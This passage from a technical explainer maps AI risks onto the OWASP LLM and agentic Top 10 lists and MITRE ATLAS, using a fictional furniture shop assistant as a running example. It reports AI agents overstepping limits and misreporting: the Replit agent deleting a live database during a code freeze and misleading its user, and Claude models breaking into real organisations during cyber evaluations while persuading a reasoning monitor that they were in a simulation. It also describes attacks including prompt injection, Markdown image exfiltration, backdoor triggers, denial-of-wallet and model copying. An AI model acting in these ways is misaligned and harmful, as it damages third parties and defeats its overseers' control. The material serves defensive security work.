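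The rule is clearer than some of OWASP's examples. Sonatype's *LLM Embedding Security* reports that the 2025 edition illustrated vector weaknesses with white text hidden in a document that an application later retrieved. That is also a textbook indirect injection. Invicti describes the vector category's scope as unchanged in 2026, so classifying such a case as a vector weakness isn't necessarily wrong.

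No similar rule separates poisoning from injection when the page contains a false policy but no hidden instructions. The false policy alters the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend, which is all that the definition of injection requires. HackerDNA's contrast between built-in harm and harm injected while the application runs also points to injection, because the model reads the page at runtime. Yet OWASP expressly includes retrieval in poisoning. Poisoning is probably the better label, because the model did what the shop wanted and relied on company documents. The shop needs to correct those documents and review who can edit them. A filter for hidden instructions would not detect the false policy.

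### A downloaded model with a hidden trigger

A company downloads a model from a public repository, and months later a certain phrase makes the model approve false claims. This incident fits the supply chain category because the company accepted a component that wasn't what it appeared to be. It also fits the poisoning category because someone built a trigger into the model and the 2026 version of that category includes model distribution.

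The 2025 edition had the same overlap. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers manipulated data that introduces backdoors, but OWASP's summary of the supply chain category also mentions the integrity of training data and models. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* notes that the 2025 poisoning entry warned that models from shared repositories can contain backdoors or malware. So malware that runs when a file loads could be classified as poisoning as well as a supply chain problem.

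The Top 10 supports both labels for the downloaded model and has no rule for choosing between them. OWASP's *Development-time threats* comes closer to settling this because it distinguishes data poisoning, tampering in the developer's own environment and "supply-chain model poisoning". The last term describes the downloaded model exactly, but it comes from a different guide and isn't a Top 10 category.

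Where the tampering happened helps determine how to classify it. If the furniture shop fine-tunes its own model on emails that an attacker has corrupted, this is poisoning, with no supplier involved. If someone tampered with the model before the shop received it, a report should list both poisoning and supply-chain compromise and name the supplier. The shop's developers can't repair the supplier's training data, but they can stop using the model and find out which other applications contain it.

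## Disclosure, unsafe output, false output and runaway cost

A hostile email or poisoned document that gets inside an application can cause it to reveal information, pass on unsafe or false output, or run up costs. Five OWASP categories cover these results, several of which can also occur without an attacker.

### Sensitive information disclosure

Under the 2026 definition, sensitive information disclosure occurs when a system built on an LLM exposes confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. The channel can be the reply to the user, but Respan lists others that the entry covers, including the values a model passes to a tool, its written reasoning, retrieved passages and logs. Response times and answer length also count if someone can infer private facts from them. If the furniture shop's assistant refuses to give a stranger a customer's address,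 but the application copies the whole context into a log that every contractor can read, the address has still leaked.

A model can reveal text from its training data. According to HackerDNA, OWASP cites a November 2023 attack in which prompts full of repeated tokens made OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo produce more than 10,000 unique memorised training examples for about $200. The shop can't remove anything from its provider's training data, but if it fine-tunes a model on old support emails, a similar attack could expose its customers' information.

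HackerDNA considers most real leaks mundane. A company points its retrieval system at a shared drive, and the search works as intended, but the drive holds a document that should never have been indexed. Infosecurity Magazine describes a different typical route, in which users accidentally enter personal or financial details that the system later shows to someone else. Neither source gives figures to support its account.

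Other leaks bypass the model. In March 2026 the security company CodeWall wrote that its autonomous agent had found serious flaws in McKinsey's AI system, Lilli, including SQL injection, access to other users' data and entry points that required no login. McKinsey said that it fixed the problems within hours and that outside investigators found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data. Promptfoo describes the case as an application security incident that reached an AI system, not a jailbreak.

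The Hacker News' *LLM Security* reports another example, CVE-2026-7482 in Ollama, a program for running models on the user's own computers. The vulnerability could let a remote attacker without an account read everything in the program's memory, and it probably affected more than 300,000 servers.

OWASP's definition is broad enough to cover both cases, but redacting the model's replies would not have prevented either. Developers fixing such flaws will get more help from the web Top 10 or CWE.

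For leaks that do involve the model, DeepStrike's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* recommends redacting inputs and outputs, limiting what each user can retrieve, and training with differential privacy, which restricts how much a model can learn from any single record. Limiting retrieval probably helps the shop most, because an address that never enters the context can't appear in the reply. Redaction works well on data with a fixed format, such as card numbers, but is much less reliable on a sentence like "leave it with the neighbour, she's in hospital until Friday".

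### Why system prompt leakage became hidden context exposure

Hidden context exposure occurs when someone extracts, infers or reconstructs, without authorisation, instructions or operational material that the application gives the model but users are not meant to see. The 2025 category's name referred only to the system prompt. Invicti argues that the old name implied a narrow, containable problem in which an attacker learns only the developer's instructions.

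An attacker may learn more from the rest of the context. A tool description contains the tool's name and the values it accepts, and retrieved policy text may explain how the company decides which claims to investigate. The 2026 category therefore covers these too. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* had already warned developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. OWASP now extends that advice to the whole context and tells designers to assume that outsiders can discover all of it.

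Whether a leak matters depends on what the text contains and on what the application does with it. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* puts the severity anywhere from informational, when the text holds no secrets and no security logic, to critical, when it holds credentials or when the application relies on secrecy to control access. The range looks like this in the furniture shop:

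| What leaks | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|
| An instruction to be polite and use British spelling | Nothing |
| The £100 refund limit, which the tool's code also enforces | The knowledge that a false claim for £99 won't go to staff |
| The £100 refund limit, which exists only in the system prompt | The exact rule that an injection has to override |
| The refund tool's name and the values it accepts | A way to write a more precise hidden instruction |
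| The password for the payment system | A route to the money that doesn't involve the assistant |

The same sentence about £100 appears twice in the table. Leaking it is either a nuisance or a step towards the armchair fraud, depending only on the refund tool's code.

SecureFlag gives a similar example, in which a support chatbot's system prompt sends users with the tier label GOLD_42A to a premium agent. An attacker extracts the label and poses as a premium customer. This works only if the application accepts a label the user types. If it took the tier from the customer's account, knowing the label wouldn't help the attacker.

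Extraction can succeed even if a model never recites its instructions. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) draws on research by the internet security company Akamai into more than 170 live assistants. An assistant could resist a direct request for sensitive information and still reveal its tools, its knowledge sources and the limits of what it would do. Meiri doesn't say how many of the assistants did so. Akamai is about to sell a detector for this kind of probing, which is hard to distinguish from normal use because honest customers often ask questions like "can you give me a refund?" and "what can't you help with?"

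SecureFlag's main remedies are to keep secrets out of the context and to enforce permissions in separate systems. Developers should also give the model only the tools each task needs and leave hints about access rules out of the tool descriptions. Rate limits can slow an attacker down and logging can record the attack, but neither makes the hidden text safe to rely on. The shop's developers could imagine publishing the entire context on the company website, and then move any line they would want to delete first to somewhere outside the context.

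### A password in the system prompt

Suppose a developer puts the payment system's password in the system prompt, and a customer gets the assistant to repeat it. This is hidden context exposure, because the customer extracted text the developer meant to hide. It is also sensitive information disclosure. Invicti reports that the 2026 guide treats exposed credentials in the context as disclosure in their own right.

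Hidden context exposure and disclosure overlap because the first describes where the text came from and the second describes what kind of data it was. If only the refund limit leaks and the shop doesn't class it as confidential, the case is hidden context exposure alone. If a faulty search retrieves another customer's address and the assistant reveals it, disclosure is the better label. The address passed through the context, but it is neither an instruction nor operational material.

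A report on the password should list both categories and put disclosure first, because changing the password is urgent. Adding "never reveal this password" to the prompt would not fix the flaw. The shop should change the password even if no customer extracted it, because the application has been sending it to the model provider with every request and may have logged it.

### One reply in a browser, a database and a terminal

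Improper output handling means passing a model's output to other software without adequate checks. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* explains that anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, which gives users indirect access to whatever the output reaches. It recommends treating the model like any other user and never trusting its output.

Suppose an attacker's email gets the shop's assistant to include carefully chosen characters in its reply. The application shows the reply to staff on a web page, saves it in a database and writes it to a log. Developers read the log in a terminal, a text window for typing commands and seeing the results.

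If the model's reply contains a script and the web page inserts it unchanged, the browser runs the script with the access of the employee viewing the page. This is cross-site scripting, a familiar flaw in ordinary websites. The usual remedy is HTML encoding, which replaces characters such as angle brackets with codes that the browser displays as text rather than interpreting as markup.

The application should also refuse to load images from unapproved sites. Many chat interfaces accept Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and automatically fetch any image that the text refers to. An attacker can get the model to put private data into the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the browser requests the image, it sends the data to that server, even though no script has run and nobody has clicked anything.

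Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* reports that a single email could trigger EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that leaked secrets through rendered Markdown, and that Microsoft patched it in May 2025. The injection and the rendering were separate failures, so blocking the outgoing request would have closed that route even if the model had still followed the email's instructions. Official scores of the flaw's severity differ considerably. According to DeepStrike, Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

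If the application pastes the model's reply into a database command, it risks SQL injection, just as it would with text from a form field. A quotation mark in the reply can end the text early and turn the rest into instructions. A parameterised query prevents this. HTML encoding is the wrong tool here because it is designed for browsers, and it would also fill the shop's records with codes that make no sense in a printed letter.

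A parameterised query protects the database only when the developer writes the command and the model supplies a value. Some applications let the model write the whole command, so that a manager can ask "how many lamps did we sell in May?" Parameterisation doesn't help here, because the model's output is the command. OWASP gives the example of a user who asks such a system to delete every table. The application should run the model's commands under a read-only account that can access only the tables the manager is allowed to see.

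The 2026 edition adds terminals, many of which act on ANSI escape sequences. These are short strings that begin with an invisible control character and can change colours, move the cursor or erase lines. A reply containing one could erase the log line about a £380 refund from the developer's screen, although the line would still be in the file. HTML encoding usually leaves the control character in place, and a parameterised query stores it unchanged, so the application or the log viewer has to remove such characters or print them visibly.

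If an application passes a model's output directly to a system shell, which runs text as commands rather than just displaying it, an attacker may gain control of the computer. Developers should limit the model to a fixed set of operations and check each value it supplies.

| Destination | What can go wrong | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The reply runs a script or fetches an attacker's image | Encode the text as HTML and block images from unapproved sites |
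| Database, when the model supplies a value | The value changes the command | Use a parameterised query |
| Database, when the model writes the command | The command reads or deletes too much | Use an account with narrow, read-only access |
| Terminal | Control characters hide or alter what a developer sees | Remove the characters or make them visible |
| System shell | The text runs as a command | Allow only fixed operations with checked values |

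The shop should therefore store the model's original reply and clean it separately for each destination, because cleaning it once on arrival won't make it safe everywhere. The techniques are old, but it is difficult to find every destination, including those added later, such as a new log viewer.

### Does a false answer belong on a security list?

OWASP defines misinformation as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. Causes include biased data, ambiguous prompts and hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but invented content. Misinformation can occur without an attack, so one could reasonably ask why it is a security risk rather than a quality problem.

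One argument for leaving false output off the list of security threats is that security teams lack the knowledge to catch it. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline money by making a false statement about bereavement fares. Someone who knew the fare rules was much better able to catch that error than an expert on attacks, and blocking hostile accounts would not have helped.

The definition also doesn't set a clear limit on what counts. If the furniture shop's assistant gives the wrong delivery day and a customer stays at home for nothing, false output has influenced a decision. A security team can't use a category that includes every consequential mistake to decide which mistakes to work on.

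The incident record doesn't settle the matter either, because part of it comes from a database of AI harm that includes cases without an attacker. Misinformation's high count therefore depends partly on an earlier decision to include such cases. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* says the record shows that the most expensive failures involved no attacker. But the count doesn't measure severity, so it can't support a claim about expense. Mend.io sells tools that check AI-written code, which gives it a reason to stress such failures.

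On the other side, security has always covered accidents as well as attacks. Companies keep backups to guard against fires and employee mistakes as well as theft, and most of NIST's definitions of a threat describe a circumstance or event rather than an attacker. The same control may also protect against both kinds of failure. A £100 limit in the refund tool caps the loss whether the model followed a hidden instruction or misread an honest email.

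Attackers can also exploit model errors that they didn't cause. OWASP's 2025 entry on output handling cites a news report that developers had downloaded software packages invented by AI. In slopsquatting, an attacker publishes a malicious package under a name that a model has invented and waits for someone to install it.

The case for classifying false output as a security threat is strong when it can affect money, access rights, code or business records, and weak when it can only give a customer bad advice, such as how to assemble a lamp. Bad advice still needs correcting, but the product team can do that without a security review.

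### How a false answer becomes a wrong action

In a chat window, a person may notice a false answer before acting on it. Once the output drives other software, there may be nobody left to notice. Suppose the furniture shop lets its assistant update delivery records:

1. A customer asks where a sofa is. The courier's system lists it as delayed.
2. The model wrongly concludes that the sofa is lost and marks the order "lost in transit".
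3. That night, another program finds the order and sends a second sofa.
4. A third program files an insurance claim against the courier.
5. The first sofa arrives on Thursday and the second on Friday.

Every program downstream of the model worked correctly. "Lost in transit" was a valid status, and nothing in the record showed that the model had guessed. Staff saw the insurance claim several steps after the original mistake.

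OWASP's recommended mitigations include basing outputs on authoritative, current sources and having the model verify claims before it acts. In the sofa case, the model needed the courier's data, but having it wasn't enough because the model misread it. If the same model checks its own answer, it may repeat the error. Mend.io argues that when models from the same family write and check code, they share blind spots. With a few lines of ordinary code, the replacement program could query the courier's system directly and send nothing unless the courier also lists the parcel as lost.

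Excessive agency covers how much the assistant should be able to change. But the status would still be false if the assistant had narrower permissions, and an employee who read "lost in transit" might have ordered the second sofa by hand.

### Output that people believe and output that software executes

Respan reports that OWASP separates misinformation, which concerns wrong output, from improper output handling, which concerns the unsafe use of output. Either problem can occur without the other, as when an accurate reply contains a script that attacks the browser, or harmless plain text states a refund policy that doesn't exist.

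Misinformation and improper output can't be told apart by whether a person believes the output or software executes it. In the sofa case, software acted on the false status without any human involvement. Software can also run a database command that the model wrote safely but that adds up the wrong month's sales.

A better test is what information is needed to catch the problem. The case is improper output handling if knowing the destination's format is enough, and misinformation if someone has to compare the output with the facts. Neutralising a script only requires knowing how a browser interprets text, while catching the false status requires knowing where the sofa is.

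| Output | What a check must know | Category |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate reply with a script in it | How the browser reads markup | Improper output handling |
| A false refund policy in plain text | The real policy | Misinformation |
| A valid order status that is untrue | What happened to the order | Misinformation |
| A correct summary with terminal control characters | How the terminal reads text | Improper output handling |

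A software package that the model invents remains hard to classify. Its false name is misinformation. OWASP's 2025 edition discussed such packages under improper output handling, because developers used the model's suggestion without checking it. If an attacker has published malware under the name, the 2026 edition treats the case as a supply chain attack. A useful report would record the false name, the unchecked use and any malware, since each has a different fix: a model that invents fewer names, a rule that developers install only approved packages, and a scan of the packages.

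Insecure code from an AI assistant doesn't fit the test well either, because a reviewer has to understand what the program is supposed to do. OWASP still puts such code under improper output handling. That makes sense if the failure is that a company ran the code without reviewing it, but it extends the category well beyond missing encoding.

### The price of a single request

Unbounded consumption occurs when an application allows excessive and uncontrolled inference (running a model to produce output). An attacker can use this to slow or stop the service, run up the operator's bill or collect enough answers to copy the model. The 2026 edition emphasizes cost asymmetry, in which the attacker pays almost nothing for a request that is expensive to answer.

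Most providers charge by the token, with separate prices for input and output. If one request from a user leads to *k* similar calls to the model, its cost is

*k* × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

In this example, the furniture shop pays £2 per million input tokens and £10 per million output tokens. These are round figures for illustration, not any provider's prices.

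| Email to the assistant | Input tokens per call | Output tokens per call | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question about a lamp | 3,000 | 300 | 1 | £0.006 + £0.003 = £0.009 |
| A huge attachment that needs a long analysis | 150,000 | 20,000 | 1 | £0.30 + £0.20 = £0.50 |
| The same attachment, with 20 rounds of tool use | 150,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 20 × £0.50 = £10 |

The last email costs the shop about 1,100 times as much as the first, while the attacker pays almost nothing to send either. Even a short reply can be expensive, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer and providers usually charge for those steps. An agent adds to the cost because it rereads much of the context on each round.

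Suppose the shop limits each sender to 60 requests an hour and counts every email as one request, whether ordinary or expensive. Even a customer who sent 60 ordinary questions an hour would cost the shop at most 54p an hour. An attacker who sent 60 of the expensive emails an hour would cost it £600 an hour, or £8,400 between six in the evening and eight the next morning, without exceeding the limit.

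A spending limit of £5 per sender per day would stop the attacker after ten of the 20 calls in the first expensive email. The ordinary customer could ask 555 questions before reaching the limit. To enforce it, the application has to estimate the cost of each call before making it. If the shop checked its spending only against the monthly invoice, it would discover the loss too late to prevent it.

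One person can have many email addresses, so the shop also needs an overall daily limit. It would spend about £3 a day on 10,000 ordinary emails a month, so a limit of £50 is well above normal use. An attacker with ten addresses could still use up the £50 at £5 each, and the assistant would then stop answering everyone. This interruption is usually better than an uncapped bill, particularly if the application has a cheap fallback, such as passing new emails to staff.

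OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* already described "denial of wallet" attacks, which exploit pay-per-use pricing to run up ruinous bills. Its mitigations included input size limits, request quotas, timeouts and limits on queued actions, but no spending cap. A size limit would stop a huge attachment, but not a short question that triggers a long chain of reasoning. The 2026 entry adds spending caps, cost controls that account for tokens, and circuit breakers that halt an agent that runs too long.

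Published cost estimates need checking. StackHawk's *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM10* put the price of a 200,000-token request at $4 to $20 for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and warned that 500 of them could cost tens of thousands of dollars. At those prices, 500 requests would cost $2,000 to $10,000. That is still a lot for a small company, but the models are old, so anyone planning a budget should use current prices and the token counts in their own logs.

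OWASP also refers to an incident in which an attacker manipulated the limits on the programming interface of Sourcegraph, a company that makes tools for programmers. A limit protects the budget only if outsiders can't change it, so the shop should guard the account that sets its spending caps as carefully as the one that issues refunds.

Spending caps are less effective against copying, because someone can send a model cheap, ordinary-looking questions for months and train another model on the answers. OWASP's 2025 entry suggests revealing less about the probabilities behind each answer and monitoring for unusual patterns of use. The furniture shop has little at stake because the model belongs to its provider. It would have more to lose if it fine-tuned a model on years of its own support emails and a competitor could reproduce that model by asking enough questions.

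## Models that act: excessive agency and the separate list for agents

A false answer or a hidden instruction can do more damage when the model can act on it. OWASP classifies this risk as excessive agency, third on its 2026 list. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The 2026 edition keeps this definition. The trigger can be an attacker, a badly written prompt or a weak model.

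### Three causes in one refund tool

OWASP names three root causes of excessive agency. With excessive functionality, the model can call functions that the application doesn't need. With excessive permissions, the account a tool uses can do more in other systems than the tool's job requires. With excessive autonomy, high-impact actions go ahead without an independent check.

Suppose the furniture shop's refund tool can only refund orders. It can access only the orders of the customer who wrote in, and staff must approve any refund above £100. Each row below changes one thing about this tool.

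| Cause | What is different | What a hostile email can obtain | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many functions | The shop tried issuing gift cards through the assistant, dropped the idea and left the function in place | A £90 gift card | Delete the function |
| Too many permissions | The tool's account can reach every customer's orders | An £80 refund on an accomplice's order | Restrict each request to the sender's orders |
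| Too much autonomy | The tool pays large refunds without waiting for staff | £380 for an armchair | Hold the payment until staff approve it |

In the first row, the payment system uses the same permission for gift cards and refunds, so the account has no more access than it needs. In the third row, the account needs permission to pay £380 because the tool also pays large refunds after staff approve them.

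The original armchair fraud is a case of excessive autonomy if the shop meant large refunds to go through the assistant's tool after approval. If staff were supposed to pay large refunds through their own screen, the assistant never needed the right to pay more than £100, so its permissions were excessive too.

OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a person's email using a plugin that can also send messages. A hostile email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A read-only plugin, a read-only login or a rule that the user must press "send" would each prevent this, because the theft requires a send function, permission to send and no user approval. OWASP treats logging and rate limits as ways to reduce the damage, not to prevent the attack.

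According to Respan, the 2026 edition also tells developers to keep credentials in trusted code and to recheck each privileged request when it runs. In the shop, ordinary code would compare the order, customer and amount with the company's records just before paying.

Larry Maccherone, the critic of approval gates, told ReversingLabs that the cure for excessive agency is "more agency — pointed at the right thing". He argues that a system can repair its own security gaps only if it has enough freedom. That is a fair warning against removing powers indiscriminately, but OWASP's test would remove only those the job doesn't require. An agent that repairs code needs permission to edit it, but not to delete the customer database.

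### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew of a similar problem long before generative AI. In the textbook example, a compiler has permission to write to its owner's billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output to that file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The compiler is a confused deputy because it uses its own authority to carry out someone else's request.

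*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a version with two agents. A coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a site for storing code. During a handover, the token leaks to a less privileged agent that coordinates tasks. An attacker then sends the second agent a request, and the agent uses the token to make a private repository public.

An assistant can be a confused deputy without having excessive agency. If a hidden instruction makes it issue a £60 refund through a tool whose limits are all correct, it has misused a power that it needs. Excessive agency can also exist when nobody is trying to confuse the assistant, which might misread an honest question about delivery and refund a sofa.

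The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to make it act with the requester's authority, which OWASP also recommends for tools. This would protect the billing file, but not the victim of an indirect injection. Sotiropoulos points out that in EchoLeak, Copilot leaked data using the victim's own permissions.

### When a component becomes an actor

OWASP published its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) explains that the project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to go deeper into agent security.

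The 2026 LLM list then drew a boundary between the two documents. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model used as a component inside an application. The agentic list applies once the model is an actor, meaning it can use tools, remember earlier sessions and affect other systems.

It is unclear whether an actor must have all three. The furniture shop's basic assistant can lose money through its refund tool, but it doesn't remember one email when it reads the next, so on a strict reading it would still be a component. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* uses "or" where Invicti uses "and", so any one of several features is enough, such as a tool, a memory or a link to another agent. The looser reading is more useful, because a refund tool needs securing whether or not the assistant has a memory.

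Excessive agency fits awkwardly in the component list because a model without tools can hardly have excessive agency. OWASP handles this by cross-referencing the agentic list in its entries on excessive agency and unbounded consumption. It also advises people to read both lists, and Respan notes that many real incidents fall on the boundary between them. AWS's agency scopes grade the move from model to agent in four steps instead of drawing a single boundary.

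### The ten agentic entries

| Entry | What happens | Relation to the LLM list |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text replaces the goal that the agent is pursuing | Refines prompt injection |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Refines excessive agency |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with credentials or roles that it shouldn't have, often inherited from a user or another agent | Refines excessive agency |
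| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent loads a tampered or fake tool, prompt or partner agent while it runs | Refines supply chain |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Crafted input leads the agent to write or run harmful code | Refines improper output handling |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | An attacker plants false information that the agent relies on later | Refines data and model poisoning, and overlaps with vector weaknesses |
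| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | New |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through linked agents and grows | Mostly new, though misinformation can start it |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because the agent's explanation is convincing | Partly new, and extends misinformation |
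| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and becomes an insider threat | New |

CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* reports that every agentic entry cross-references entries on the LLM list. This includes the new entries, meaning those whose main failure no LLM category describes.

Sotiropoulos illustrates cascading failures with a company whose cyber defence consists of several agents. One agent mistakes ordinary traffic for a coordinated attack. The others accept the alert and shut down systems or isolate parts of the network, causing an outage. In the example for human-agent trust exploitation, a poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's policy check. The assistant tells a finance worker that a supplier payment meets the policy requirements, and the worker approves the fraudulent payment.

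The furniture shop's assistant works alone, so the shop can skip the entry on communication between agents. The entry would apply if the shop added a second agent to reorder stock and let the two exchange messages.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks", but they name a specific case for only six of the ten entries, and those cases differ in how much harm they did. Their example of goal hijack is EchoLeak, and Fidelis Security reports no evidence that anyone exploited it before Microsoft fixed it. Their example of a rogue agent, the deletion of a database on Replit, did real damage.

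### The database deletion on Replit

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In 2025 its agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody should change the live system. The agent then misled the user about recovering the data, according to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Sotiropoulos adds that the agent had hallucinated a maintenance task before it ran the command and continued afterwards as if nothing were wrong. Neither account mentions an attacker.

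On the LLM list, the deletion is a clear case of excessive agency. The agent had permission to delete live data, and no independent check stopped the command. The freeze evidently left the agent's write access in place, and removing that access would have saved the database. The false statements about recovery belong under misinformation, because a user who believes the data is gone may stop trying to restore it.

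OWASP classifies the case under rogue agents in its agentic list. The case also fits tool misuse, since the agent used a legitimate database command with a destructive result. It fits identity and privilege abuse as well if that entry is interpreted as it is in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, which includes credentials that are too broad even when nobody has compromised a system.

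The label affects which fix is chosen. For rogue agents, Palo Alto Networks recommends monitoring for unusual behaviour and having a way to cut off an agent's access. These measures are sensible, but a single command can delete a database before anyone reacts. Treating the case as excessive agency leads to removing the agent's permission to delete live data, which prevents the deletion whatever prompted the command. The word "rogue" also suggests a hidden purpose, when the false statements may have been hallucinations, like the maintenance task.

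### Tests that reached real companies

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant that it did. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes with its released models.

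| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | It broke into unrelated organisations' accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real |
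| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents and called them closer to operational failures. The company has since revised that view and now also finds two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

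When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the results that way in about 1% of its actions. This suggests that the model could recognise the signs but that the preceding context biased how it read them.

OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers these incidents because it includes damage from unexpected output, whatever the cause. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* uses a narrower definition, describing a model that someone can trick into harmful actions. That definition would exclude these incidents, because nobody tricked Claude in the tests.

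Excessive permissions fits best among the three causes, since the exercises didn't require the open internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Autonomy also contributed, because each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours and no person intervened between the model's actions.

The category fits less well when an agent acquires powers that nobody gave it. Mythos 5 entered the vendor's database with credentials it had collected along the way. Reviewing its initial permissions would not have revealed this access, although a closed network would have kept the model from getting that far. Identity and privilege abuse is a better category for the use of leaked credentials.

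Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took unauthorised actions online. Because the access was intentional, the institute couldn't simply close it as a configuration error. It would need to ask which sites the test required and which actions needed approval.

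The most obvious agentic entry, rogue agents, fits only partly. Sotiropoulos and colleagues include misalignment in that entry, and Anthropic did find misalignment. But they also mention concealment and self-directed action, whereas Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the assigned exercises and never attempted to hide what they had done.

The agentic list's short definitions mostly assume an adversary. In Sotiropoulos's slides, attackers manipulate goals, adversaries poison memory, and rogue agents are "compromised or malicious". Only the entry for cascading failures explicitly includes an ordinary fault. Excessive agency, the older category, is therefore easier to apply to accidents than several of the entries that refine it.

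A classification built around an adversary can still describe what the affected companies experienced. To them, a malicious package or a login with leaked credentials looks the same whoever is behind it, and they can respond the same way. PyPI, the public store of Python software where Mythos 5 had published its package, removed it within an hour. But calling the model an attacker doesn't explain why it continued or what the tester should repair. The tester needs to know that the network was open and that the prompt set no scope.

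Adding the scope to the prompt would have helped, but not reliably. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, the model stopped immediately in 90% of cases. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in only 40%.

Anthropic's new live blocking monitors reliably caught these behaviours in tests, but a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this too.

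### One list or two?

A10 Networks argues for two lists because every agent inherits the risks of its model, while many applications that use a model take no actions. A team whose chatbot only answers questions about opening hours has little use for advice on forged messages between agents. Investigators also need different evidence, which CyberSaint lists as prompts and responses for LLM applications, and tool calls and messages between agents for agentic ones.

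A single list would also have to leave more out, because ten entries are too few to cover both the details of similarity search and the ways one agent can inherit another's credentials.

The main argument against two lists is that they overlap. Fidelis Security gives the example of a support bot that should only look up orders but can also issue refunds, because its access token grants too many permissions. Fidelis classifies this as tool misuse, which it says OWASP presents as the agentic evolution of excessive agency. But the token problem also fits identity and privilege abuse, and Lakera connects excessive agency with both entries. Someone classifying the flaw could reasonably choose excessive agency from one list, or either tool misuse or identity and privilege abuse from the other.

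The overlap can distort statistics. The armchair fraud counts as prompt injection and excessive agency on the LLM list, and as goal hijack and tool misuse on the agentic list. If the shop suffered 12 such frauds in a year and counted every label separately, it would record 48 findings. It should count each fraud once and attach all the labels that help with repairs.

Cycode refers readers to another OWASP Top 10 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. An agent that uses MCP could therefore fall under three lists rather than two.

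Products also cross the boundary as they gain features. Suppose the shop launches a chatbot in March that only answers questions about furniture. It gains an order lookup in May, the refund tool in July, and a memory of earlier conversations in September. The model stays the same, and each release looks like a small improvement. If the shop assigned the chatbot to the LLM list in March and never reviewed that decision, it would not have checked the agentic list when the chatbot began paying refunds.

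Mend.io recommends recording what each AI component can do instead of sorting components by list. It asks whether a component can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, what it can write to, and what depends on that. The shop could require these answers with every release. The refund tool would then trigger a review against the agentic list in July, before the chatbot could issue refunds.

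## How MITRE ATLAS organises attacks on AI systems

OWASP's lists help the furniture shop look for weak points in its assistant, but they don't describe an attack from start to finish. ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, gives each kind of step in an attack a name and a number, so investigators at different companies can record that step the same way.

### From the threat matrix of 2020

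ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors. Until then, anyone researching attacks on machine learning had to search academic papers, company blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary.

CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes an early case. In 2020 Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find flaws, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model enough to build a working copy and searched the copy for inputs it handled badly. The team then used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused, without touching any code.

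MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in June 2021, with a website and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). It added the entry for prompt injection in October 2023.

### The parts of an entry

| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
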